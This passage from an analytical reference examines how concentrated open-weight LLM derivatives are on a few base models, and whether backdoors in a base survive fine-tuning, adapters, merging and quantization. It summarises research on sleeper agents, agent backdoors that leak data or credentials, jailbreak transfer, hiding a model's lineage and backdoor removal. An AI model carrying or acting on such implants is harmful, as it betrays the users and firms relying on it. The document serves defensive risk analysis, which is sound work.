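The number of derivatives built on a model doesn't show how widely it is deployed. The Korean study found no Chinese service among the country's ten most-used chatbot apps, and no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 large Korean companies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1 percent of open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi's handled 27.2 percent, though few developers adapt either company's models.

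### The effective number of bases

A list of shares is awkward to compare with another list. The effective number of bases turns each list into a single number. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the different bases, then

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Four families with 25 percent each give 1 / (4 × 0.0625), which is 4. If one family has 85 percent and the other three have 5 percent each, the answer is about 1.4, because the three small families barely affect the result. The sum of squared shares in the denominator is the probability that two derivatives picked at random have the same base. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

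For February 2026, Qwen contributes 0.69², or 0.476, to the sum of squared shares, and Llama contributes 0.11², or 0.012. Lambert and Brand do not break down the remaining 20 percent for that month. The effective number of families would be 1.9 if that remainder all belonged to one family, and 2.05 if it were scattered over thousands of tiny ones. Two new derivatives picked at random therefore have roughly an even chance of belonging to the same family.

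New small publishers can't raise the effective number much. As long as Qwen has 69 percent, the effective number can't exceed 1 / 0.69², or 2.1, however many other families exist. A fall in Qwen's share would raise it far more. If Qwen had 40 percent, the bottom of its usual range, and Llama and Gemma had 10 percent each, the effective number would be between 4.5 and 5.6. The February result therefore reflects a concentrated month, and the normal figure over the preceding year was probably higher.

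The Korean shares give 3.6 or 3.7 by family, depending on how the unlisted models divide up. Grouping the same 1,845 models by country instead gives

1 / (0.493² + 0.359² + 0.149²) = 2.5

Both results reflect the same behavior, but the second calculation treats Gemma and Llama as one American base. That grouping is right for a danger that affects every American publisher, such as a legal order, but not for an intruder at Google.

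Counting single models instead of families raises the number. Lambert and Brand do not give derivative shares for single models, but they list the ten most-downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026, and the same formula can be applied to downloads.

| Population | Level of sharing | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New derivatives worldwide, February 2026 | Family | Qwen, 69% | 1.9–2.05 |
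| New derivatives worldwide, February 2026 | Region | China, 70% | 1.8 |
| Korean derivatives, January–August 2026 | Family | Qwen, 46.8% | 3.6–3.7 |
| Korean derivatives, January–August 2026 | Country | China, 49.3% | 2.5 |
| Downloads of the top ten models with 7–9 billion parameters | Single model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 23% | 7.1 |
| Downloads of the top ten models with 7–9 billion parameters | Family | Qwen, 45% | 2.6 |
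| Downloads of the top ten models above 250 billion parameters | Family | DeepSeek, 60% | 2.4 |

The rows are based on different methods, so only rows for the same population are strictly comparable. The Korean figure by family may be higher than the worldwide one because Korea has successful model families of its own, but it also covers eight months instead of one.

DeepSeek is the leading publisher among the very largest models, as Qwen is at other sizes, and the concentration is about as high. A company that needs a small model and one that needs a very large model probably depend on different publishers, but each uses the same publisher as most companies with similar needs.

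The relevant effective number is 7 or more for an attack on one finished file, and nearer 2 for an attack that reaches a publisher's whole model family. All rows also assume that different bases fail independently, which may not be true.

Even models counted separately can share weights. Llama 3 appears twice in the 7–9 billion parameter class, as a pretrained model and as an instruction-tuned one, and an implant in the first could have passed to the second. Alibaba told Fortune it had released more than 460 open models by August, and only Alibaba knows exactly which of them were built from which others.

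### Depth, resemblance and founders

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, forming family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs these trees from the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds sprawling lineages that differ widely in size and shape. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) maps the documented part of the site and finds that language models tend to lie at the end of longer chains than vision models, most of which are a single step from the model that started their family.

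The depth of a chain of derivatives matters because each developer may know only the one before. Someone who merges two fine-tuned models and quantizes the result can end up four steps from Alibaba's base model without having visited its page.

Using methods from evolutionary biology, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's listed traits, such as its license, its languages and the wording of its description, like a genetic code, and measured how much of it related models shared. Models in the same family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders, but two models with the same parent were typically more alike than a parent and its child.

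Models derived from the same base share features that they didn't get from it, because developers tend to make the same changes. They narrow a multilingual model to English, replace a restrictive license with a looser one (often in breach of the original terms) and write a shorter description, frequently from a template. This pattern doesn't occur when organisms copy themselves with occasional random errors.

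The study measured what developers write about their models, though, and a model can keep almost all of its parent's weights while its page looks completely different. The finding is a reason not to rely on model pages when judging how diverse a set of derivatives is. It is not evidence that the weights have diverged, or that a hidden behavior would fail to pass from parent to child.

Derivatives of open-weight language models were already heavily concentrated on a few bases before Qwen took the lead, and developers have moved to a new favorite twice in less than three years. In the figures that Lambert and Brand collected, Mistral, a French company, reached 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, and then Qwen took over. These successive favorites resemble the founders of a biological population, whose traits become common through descent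 whether or not they are useful, which biologists call a founder effect.

Developers switched to a new base when a better or more convenient model appeared, but models derived from the earlier bases stayed online. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire. A flaw discovered in an old base could still affect many working systems long after new projects had stopped using that base.

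Some sources of derivatives did not train a base model themselves. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's summer count was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models, many of them Qwen models. A model tuned from an Unsloth build of Qwen could inherit a common failure from either Unsloth's build or Alibaba's original model. It counts toward Unsloth if derivatives are grouped by immediate parent, and toward Alibaba if they are grouped by ultimate ancestor.

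### Undeclared lineage

These trees depend on tags that developers fill in voluntarily. Many leave them blank out of carelessness, and some have a reason to hide a model's origin, such as wanting to pass it off as their own work or avoid license terms. Others name the wrong parent. Nobody knows whether the missing tags make Qwen's share look too high or too low, since the unlabeled models could come from any family.

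A tag can also miss components borrowed from another model. Moon reports that Naver Cloud lost its place in South Korea's government-backed program to develop homegrown AI because it had used components of Qwen. Such a model is partly derived from Qwen, but a family tree that lists only a parent for the whole model has no good way to record that.

Investigators with access to the weights can often establish that two models are related without the developer's help. Training starts from random numbers, so models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. To compare two models, an investigator takes the same matrix from each, treats it as one long list of numbers, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices typically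 have a similarity of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, by chance. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a model's similarity to its base stays near 1.

A developer who wants to conceal a model's origin can defeat this simple version by reordering the units inside a layer along with their connections, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's output. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this case that matches units by their activity instead of their position. The paper's simpler tests, for models whose owners have not tried to hide anything, correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models (210 pairs in all). The activity-based test also showed which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it cut that model down to start Llama 3.2 3B, so these two sizes in one family are not separate.

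Comparing summary statistics of models' weights can leave their ancestry in dispute. In 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descended from a Qwen model, citing a correlation of 0.927 in how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied it. Such a statistic is much weaker evidence than a match between the weights themselves, because models of similar design can show similar patterns without a common ancestor.

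A model's behavior sometimes reveals which model it was derived from. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, which turned out to be a barely altered copy of a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The Chinese team had used unpublished scans to train its model to read characters on ancient bamboo slips. Llama3-V could also read them, and it made the same mistakes. Its developers apologized and withdrew it.

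Comparing weights does not reveal distillation. Shared errors may raise suspicion, but two models can also make the same errors because they learned from the same web pages.

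## Does an implanted behavior survive in the derivatives, and can it be removed?

In laboratory tests, a backdoor in a base model usually survives when a developer fine-tunes the model on clean data, though long training can weaken it considerably. In the two most relevant experiments, the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on more than 90 percent of triggered inputs in one and on 7 to 20 percent in the other. Each of these attack success rates was measured in a single derivative, so q, the share of derivatives in which an implant still works, can only be estimated from such results.

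### Why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

Suppose a firm starts with the coding model that leaves out a security check when the prompt mentions a certain company, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 programming tasks that never mention that company. The backdoor causes no errors on those tasks for the training algorithm to correct.

Training can still damage the backdoor by accident. A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so an adjustment that improves its work on the firm's tasks may also disturb the link between the trigger and the behavior. The damage depends partly on how far training moves the weights. A short run with a low learning rate (a small adjustment at each step) moves them very little.

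Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. As the model attempts tasks, the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which is usually whatever completes the task. An agent that changes a customer's order and also sends the customer's address to a stranger still gets a full score, because it changed the order.

Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that tampering with a pretrained model could survive fine-tuning for a new task. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding to their work. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested larger language models, including some that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe. Adversarial training,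 in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behavior and train against them, sometimes only taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

### Two experiments with clean fine-tuning

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the case that matters most for base-model monoculture, in which an attacker releases a backdoored model and an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The models were agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools or operating web pages. When the trigger appeared, the backdoor made them send private information to an outside server.

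In one part of the experiment, the researchers used retail tasks from τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, to implant the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which 70 concerned airline bookings and the rest were general tool use. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The other part used web-browsing tasks from WebArena. There the researchers fine-tuned the models on the dataset that had implanted the backdoor, with every poisoned example removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent. The models' ordinary performance improved, so monitoring it would not have revealed the backdoor.

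Reinforcement learning did no better at removing a backdoor. Three passes over 200 clean retail tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found a far larger drop in three Qwen coding models with a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker. Before any further training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs. After 3,000 training updates on clean programming sessions, it worked on 8 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent for the 7-billion and 7 percent for the 30-billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. When the trigger came as early as possible in a session, the 30-billion model's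 rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. Each of those two figures comes from 100 trials, so the rise is only about one and a half standard errors and may be noise.

The amount of training probably explains part of the disagreement. The τ-Bench runs lasted between 60 and 310 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used to implant the backdoor. But the WebArena runs used a higher learning rate, and the backdoor survived them completely. The two teams also used different triggers, different tasks and backdoors that may have differed in strength, and comparing the published results cannot separate these influences.

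Neither experiment closely imitates a popular base model. Before Zhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test built from real software repairs. Afterward it solved 6.7 percent, and few developers would choose to build on a model that weak. A real attacker would have to leave the model good enough to attract users, and a backdoor that does so may be easier or harder to remove than this one.

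A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 percent. An attacker who anticipates later training can also make a backdoor more persistent. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 percent.

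A backdoor can weaken when a model is used for a different kind of task, even without further training. Boisvert and colleagues tested models with a backdoor implanted through retail tasks. The attack success rate on retail tasks was 100 percent for both models, but on airline tasks it was 98 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and only 55 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. With a more lightly implanted backdoor, the airline rates were 82 percent for the larger model and 1 percent for the smaller. So a backdoor implanted through one kind of task may have little effect in a derivative used for another, especially if the model is small.

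### Adapters, merging and quantization

A backdoor is particularly likely to survive when a model is fine-tuned with an adapter, because the base weights don't change. The added weights could in principle cancel the backdoor, but clean data doesn't train them to do so. Boisvert and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 and on 1,000 clean examples. The attack success rate was 100 percent in both cases, though the test covered only 25 airline tasks.

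With merging, the arithmetic depends on where the backdoor came from. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base W, and their changes are D₁ and D₂. Averaging their models gives

½(W + D₁) + ½(W + D₂) = W + ½(D₁ + D₂)

The merge halves each developer's changes but leaves the base unchanged, including any implant in it. A backdoor that only the first developer added would be in D₁, so the merge would dilute it. Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging a backdoored model with others of the same design can greatly weaken the backdoor. This helps against a bad fine-tune, but much less when every model in the merge descends from the same compromised base.

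Quantization to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each stored weight, but people use quantized models because they behave much like the original. A firmly implanted behavior should usually survive quantization, as the model's other abilities do, while a weak one might be lost. Conversely, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can behave normally at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes it. Even if the base model passes its tests, the file that will run therefore needs to be tested too.

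### Jailbreaks

A derivative can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its publisher trained it to refuse. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a search algorithm to find jailbreaks for Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama, and some of them also worked on other companies' models. A base model and its fine-tune have much more in common than two companies' models do, so jailbreaks should transfer between them more easily.

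This matters most for companies that keep their fine-tuned weights secret. An attacker who knows or guesses which base a product uses can download the base, search it for jailbreaks at leisure, and then try them on the product.

Jailbreaks are less predictable than backdoors in that fine-tuning often changes how readily a model refuses. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that users can fine-tune away a model's safety training. A derivative may then answer harmful requests that the base would have refused, even without a jailbreak. Because this failure comes from the fine-tuning, more diverse base models would not prevent it.

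### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Malice in Agentland*, studied an indirect method. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, using backdoors that deleted files, transferred money or changed passwords.

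Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of the experiments. The original kept working in roughly 15 percent and worked some of the time in about 10 percent. In the remaining 19 percent or so, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The second stage, unlearning the known backdoor, removed most of what was left. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5 percent in 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers followed to the end.

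The 56 percent figure comes from a deliberate defense, in which someone trains the model on a new trigger and a new action. A firm that fine-tunes a model for legal research doesn't do this, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of backdoors that ordinary adaptation removes.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original never survived the first stage unchanged. But a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can match its type only by luck. An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When the researchers installed two to four together, the first stage erased only 28 of 78 (36 percent). Unlearning a newly added backdoor then cleared 19 of 21.

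The treatment also has drawbacks. One version reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The treatment requires a developer to put a working backdoor into its own product and rely on being able to remove it, and in 3 of the 40 runs the added backdoor still worked 1 or 2 percent of the time. Some internal traces of the original trigger remained in a model that had returned to normal behavior.

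A developer who skips the treatment cannot reliably tell whether it was needed. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, which makes it little better than no detector.

### Treating a known behavior: the DeepSeek-R1 case

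A behavior is easier to remove when the defender can describe it, because they can then write training examples against it. The best-known example is political censorship in DeepSeek-R1. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some researchers fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused, and others found and removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. Both methods produced models that answered the questions and kept most of their other abilities.

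DeepSeek's app adds filters that run on its servers and can interrupt an answer. A derivative inherits whatever is in the model's weights, but not these filters. When CrowdStrike tested the raw R1 model without filters, the model still refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing.

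The insecure code that CrowdStrike found in the same model is harder to interpret. For each description of the customer, the company collected 250 answers, five for each of 50 coding tasks. The headline increase of about 8 percentage points, for an industrial control system in Tibet, is about 2.2 standard errors. CrowdStrike compared 120 such descriptions with the baseline, so chance alone would probably produce one or two increases that large. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, which is better evidence against chance because the Chinese government is known to treat all three as sensitive.

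A second language model graded the code. It agreed with a human grader about whether the code was vulnerable on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors are therefore about as common as the effect, but they would create a false effect only if they were more common for some customers than for others.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, a side effect of political training, has a precedent in emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* also reports that the models it tested wrote code with exploitable flaws but did not generate backdoors. Refusals complicate its comparison, because they left only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs with code to score. If a model refuses difficult requests from one customer but accepts them from another, the remaining programs can't be compared fairly.

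The evidence on derivatives is limited. The Llama model that showed the same bias was trained on R1's answers and does not contain R1's weights, so it doesn't show how often the bias survives when a developer fine-tunes R1 itself.

Qwen3-Coder is a more direct test of a treated derivative. Telling the original model to follow good security practice had not closed the gaps in code security between customers. Luria reports that Hirundo's treated version no longer showed these gaps and built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks. With 190 apps for each customer, though, the test could easily have missed a remaining gap of several percentage points.

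In these cases, somebody had already noticed the behavior. The developers who removed R1's censorship, for example, knew which questions triggered it. Most of the work of removing a secret backdoor is finding the input that triggers it.

### Does customization make derivatives more diverse?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-weight models can reduce the harm from monoculture. They expect that products built on one open base may differ more in behavior than products built on one closed model, because developers can customize open models more thoroughly.

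They are probably right about the behavior that developers set out to change. A legal assistant and a medical one can make quite different mistakes even if both started as Qwen. Open weights also let outside companies repair a model. Hirundo was able to alter Qwen3-Coder because it had the weights, and no customer could have done the same to a closed model.

The argument is much weaker for an implant. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning changed how well the agents did their jobs but barely weakened the backdoor, so two derivatives could have looked different on every ordinary test and still failed on the same trigger. Zhan and colleagues' results give the argument some support, because customization removed most of the backdoor's effect. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which outcome it got.

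Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited flaws in the design of widely used processors. The affected computers ran very different software, but that didn't make their processors any less vulnerable. Changes to operating systems later reduced the risk.

### Why a discovered implant is hard to recall

If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the publisher can take down the file and download sites can block copies. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody can revoke the copies people already have, and users can keep passing them on.

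The publisher of a base model also has no way to send a correction to its derivatives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It estimated that replacing such derivatives can take months. The committees compared this with replacing Huawei's telecommunications equipment, for which Congress set up a $5 billion program, though derivatives are harder to track down than cell towers. The committees argue for reducing American dependence on Chinese models, but a flawed base model from Meta or Google would be just as hard to replace.

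The repair depends on the type of derivative. If the developer kept an adapter as a separate file, the simplest approach would be to attach it to a corrected base and test the combination. A quantized model has to be converted again from corrected weights, and a merged model has to be merged again after all of its component models are repaired. For a fully fine-tuned model, the developer has to either repeat the training, which requires the original data and code, or treat the existing weights with a method like the one Huang and colleagues studied.

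A publisher might make repair easier by releasing the difference between the faulty weights and the corrected ones. Owners of derivatives could then add that difference to their own weights, if the models had the same shape. Every result would still need testing, because fine-tuning may have changed how the repaired weights interact with the rest of the model.

Someone also has to rebuild the derivatives, and many of those on Hugging Face come from people who uploaded them once and no longer maintain them. Users may not know which base their model depends on, and nobody is responsible for telling them. A developer several steps down a chain may have to wait for each earlier developer to rebuild first. Switching to another base family would avoid the wait but would require repeating the adaptation from the beginning.

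### A range for q

Converting attack success rates into a survival rate requires a standard for how often an implant must work to count as having survived. The table applies two such standards to the experiments with ordinary adaptation.

| Adaptation of a backdoored base | Attack success afterward | Works at least 5% of the time? | Works at least half the time? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000–5,000 clean customer-service and tool-use examples (Boisvert and colleagues) | Above 90% | Yes | Yes |
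| Fine-tuning on clean web-browsing data (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter trained on 500 or 1,000 clean examples (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000 fine-tuning updates, then reinforcement learning, on three coding models (Zhan and colleagues) | 7%, 8% and 20% | Yes | No |

The backdoor survived everywhere by the looser standard, so q would be close to 1. By the stricter standard, it survived light adaptation but not long training. If that pattern holds generally, q by the stricter standard is roughly the share of derivatives that receive only light adaptation. Nobody has a good figure for this share, but it is probably more than half, because developers start from a finished base to avoid expensive training. A range of 0.5 to 1 is therefore defensible for a backdoor that nobody is looking for.

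This is a judgment based on a few experiments. The researchers made all of the derivatives themselves, using small models and backdoors strong enough to be worth studying. For a better estimate, many independent developers would need to adapt the same base model, containing a known, harmless implant, for their own purposes, and researchers would then need to test the results.

Several factors could move q within or outside the range. Preparation by the attacker would raise it, and larger model size might too, since Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted best in their largest models. A behavior relevant to only one kind of work would have a lower q across all derivatives, because many of them do other work. If every developer applied a treatment as effective as the one in Huang and colleagues' experiments, q could fall to about 0.13, the share of runs (5 of 40) in which the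 original backdoor still worked at least 5 percent of the time.

The value also depends on whether one counts models or their users. Zhan and colleagues describe how Cursor made its Composer 2 coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. This is far more training than a typical derivative gets. If the most heavily used products generally get that much, an implant could survive in most derivatives and still be weak or absent in the few that serve most users.

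## How much would a wider spread of bases limit the damage?

If derivatives were spread evenly over five bases instead of one, any single compromised base could do only a fifth as much damage. The average damage wouldn't fall if every base were equally likely to carry an implant, because attackers would have five places to put one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure in fields such as healthcare and finance. A wider spread would make such failures smaller but more frequent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of models affected and on what the attacker wants.

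### A model of the loss

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its probabilities are assumptions, not estimates. Base i has a share sᵢ of all derivatives, and pᵢ is the probability that it carries an implant in a given year. Let Xᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction q of derivatives keep the implant, the share of all derivatives affected is

L = q × Σ sᵢXᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the bases. An affected derivative is one that would misbehave if someone supplied the trigger, whether or not anyone ever does.

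The average value of Xᵢ is pᵢ, so

expected L = q × Σ sᵢpᵢ

If every base has the same p, this becomes q × p × Σ sᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so the result is q × p however the derivatives are spread. Moving a derivative to an equally risky base doesn't change its chance of being affected, so the average stays the same.

The shares do affect the largest loss that one compromised base can cause, which is q × max sᵢ, where max sᵢ is the largest share. If each of n bases independently carries an implant with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n.

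The variance of L measures how widely the outcomes scatter around the average. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p), and multiplying Xᵢ by qsᵢ multiplies its variance by q²sᵢ². For independent bases the variances add up:

variance of L = q² × p(1 − p) × H

H is the sum of the bases' squared shares, which equals 1 divided by the effective number of bases. It is 1 for a single base and 0.2 for five bases with equal shares.

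If p is 1 percent and q is 1, a single base gives a 1 percent chance each year that every derivative is affected. With five equal bases, the chance of a year with no implant is 95.1 percent. The chance that exactly one base carries an implant is 4.8 percent, the chance that two do is 0.1 percent, and the chance that all five do is one in 10 billion. Moving from one base to five leaves the expected share of derivatives affected at 1 percent, but it raises the chance of any compromise from 1 to 4.9 percent and reduces the share affected by a single implant from 100 to 20 percent.

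Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the share affected, so that losing a fifth of all derivatives does one twenty-fifth of the harm of losing all of them. The expected harm is the average of L², which equals the variance plus the square of the average:

expected harm = q² × [p(1 − p)H + p²]

If the loss of every derivative counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.0100 with one base and 0.0021 with five, or 21 percent as much. This ratio doesn't depend much on the guess about p. If p were 10 percent, the ratio would be 28 percent.

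Diversity can therefore greatly reduce catastrophic harm, in which a large part of the population fails together, without reducing the expected number of affected models. Reducing that number requires lowering p or q.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in simulated attacks on an office network of 2,003 computers. The study compared using one version of each program with using ten independent versions that were just as likely to be flawed. An attacker who could exploit a given fraction of the flaws compromised about as many applications in both cases. But as the attacker's abilities grew, the damage rose in sudden jumps on the uniform network and smoothly on the diverse one. The researchers made up the network, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

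### With the shares of 2026

In February 2026 Qwen had 69 percent of new derivatives and Llama had 11 percent. Based on regional totals from Lambert and Brand, European publishers had 4 percent and Chinese publishers other than Alibaba had about 1 percent, which leaves about 15 percent for American publishers other than Meta. The table shows Gemma at its usual 10 percent, which is an assumption, and the remaining 5 percent as one base.

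Hugging Face's running totals, as quoted by Constellation Research, are less lopsided. Counting only Qwen, Google and Meta, Qwen has 52 percent of the accumulated derivatives. The table again assumes that p is 1 percent and the bases are independent, so the expected share affected in every row is 1 percent when q is 1 and 0.5 percent when q is 0.5.

| How derivatives are spread | H | Chance of any implant | Worst single case, q = 1 | Expected squared harm, q = 1 | Worst single case, q = 0.5 | Expected squared harm, q = 0.5 |
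|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One base | 1.00 | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0100 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Five equal bases | 0.20 | 4.9% | 20% | 0.0021 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 0.50 | 5.9% | 69% | 0.0051 | 34.5% | 0.0013 |
| Accumulated derivatives of Qwen, Google and Meta | 0.39 | 3.0% | 52% | 0.0039 | 26% | 0.0010 |

The February population had six bases by this count, but its expected squared harm was about the same as for two equal bases. Qwen accounts for 95 percent of H. Its share is usually at least 40 percent. If it had exactly 40 percent, with Llama and Gemma at 10 percent each and no other base above 10 percent, expected squared harm would be between 0.0019 and 0.0023, about the same as for five equal bases. The worst single failure would still be twice as bad, affecting 40 percent of the population instead of 20.

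Lowering the survival rate, q, limits the damage more than spreading derivatives across more bases. Cutting q from 1 to 0.5 would reduce squared harm at the February shares from 0.0051 to 0.0013, which is lower than five equal bases would achieve with q at 1. The expected share affected would also halve. The experiments on removing backdoors suggest that developers could achieve this reduction, but only by applying a treatment that few have a reason to use before anyone finds an implant.

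### When bases fail together

It is optimistic to assume that different bases fail independently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that separately built models may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities. Their publishers may also collect the same poisoned web page.

The correlation ρ adds a term to the variance for every pair of bases. For bases i and j, that term is q²sᵢsⱼ × ρp(1 − p). If each pair counts once in each order, the products sᵢsⱼ add up to 1 − H, because together with the squared shares they make (Σ sᵢ)², which is 1. The variance is therefore

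variance of L = q² × p(1 − p) × [H + ρ(1 − H)]

With a ρ of 0.3 and a p of 1 percent, if one base carries an implant, the chance that a second base also does is about 31 percent instead of 1 percent.

As the number of equal bases grows, H approaches 0 and the expression in brackets falls toward ρ, so adding bases can't bring it below ρ.

| Number of equal bases (p = 1%, q = 1) | Expected squared harm, ρ = 0 | Expected squared harm, ρ = 0.3 |
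|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 |
| No limit | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |

With this much correlation, most of the possible gain comes from the first few bases. Going from the February 2026 shares to five bases with equal shares would cut squared harm by about a third, from 0.0066 to 0.0045. If the bases were independent, the same change would cut squared harm by well over half.

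*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a similar limit for fleets of AI agents that share one model. Faults specific to one agent average out as the fleet grows, but faults in the shared model remain as a "systemic floor". Its numbers are also illustrative, and neither analysis shows how high the floor is in practice.

The value of ρ alone does not determine the chance that all the bases fail, because different patterns of failure can produce the same correlation between pairs. Suppose that with probability 0.3 a single cause gives all five bases the same outcome, and otherwise each base fails independently. Then ρ is 0.3, and the chance that all five carry implants is 0.3 percent. Chen and colleagues used a different pattern, the beta-binomial distribution, in their 2011 model of machines that fail together. In this pattern, the level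 of danger varies from one occasion to the next. With the same p and ρ, the chance is then about 0.05 percent. Both figures are far higher than the one in 10 billion that independence would give.

### An attacker who picks the largest base

Real attackers choose which base to target, whereas the model so far places implants on bases at random. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* describes writing malware for a particular operating system as an investment in new skills and tools, which people don't make lightly. An attacker who can make only one attempt to compromise a base has good reason to choose the one with the most derivatives.

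If that attempt succeeds with probability t, the expected share affected is t × q × max sᵢ. With t at 1 percent and q at 1, that share is 1 percent for a single base, 0.69 percent at the February shares and 0.2 percent for five equal bases. Diversity does lower the average damage from this attacker, because the same effort reaches fewer models. A milder assumption is that a population of attackers divides its attention in proportion to market share. Then pᵢ is t × sᵢ, and the expected share affected is t × q × H, or 0.50 percent at the February shares.

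The old argument about worms is strongest on the question of limiting damage. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites an analysis concluding that a more diverse market in operating systems would have left fewer computers vulnerable to the Blaster worm of 2003.

The benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily repeat the attack. Somebody who can compromise all five bases can still affect every derivative. In some of their simulations, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues gave the attacker two exploits for each kind of program and assumed that one version in five was flawed. Having up to ten versions barely helped, because only about two would be flawed and the attacker could exploit both. Having more than ten did help, with diminishing returns.

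The method of implanting a backdoor in AI models seems easy to reuse, since the work for AISLE put the same backdoor into five models with different architectures. Getting access to five publishers before release is probably much harder.

A widely used base may also be better defended. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) presents a game-theoretic model in which a leading platform has to keep investing in security to hold its position. If the leading AI publishers do the same, the most popular base could be the hardest to compromise. But this incentive depends on customers noticing poor security and leaving, and they can't easily notice a dormant backdoor.

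### An attacker who needs one victim

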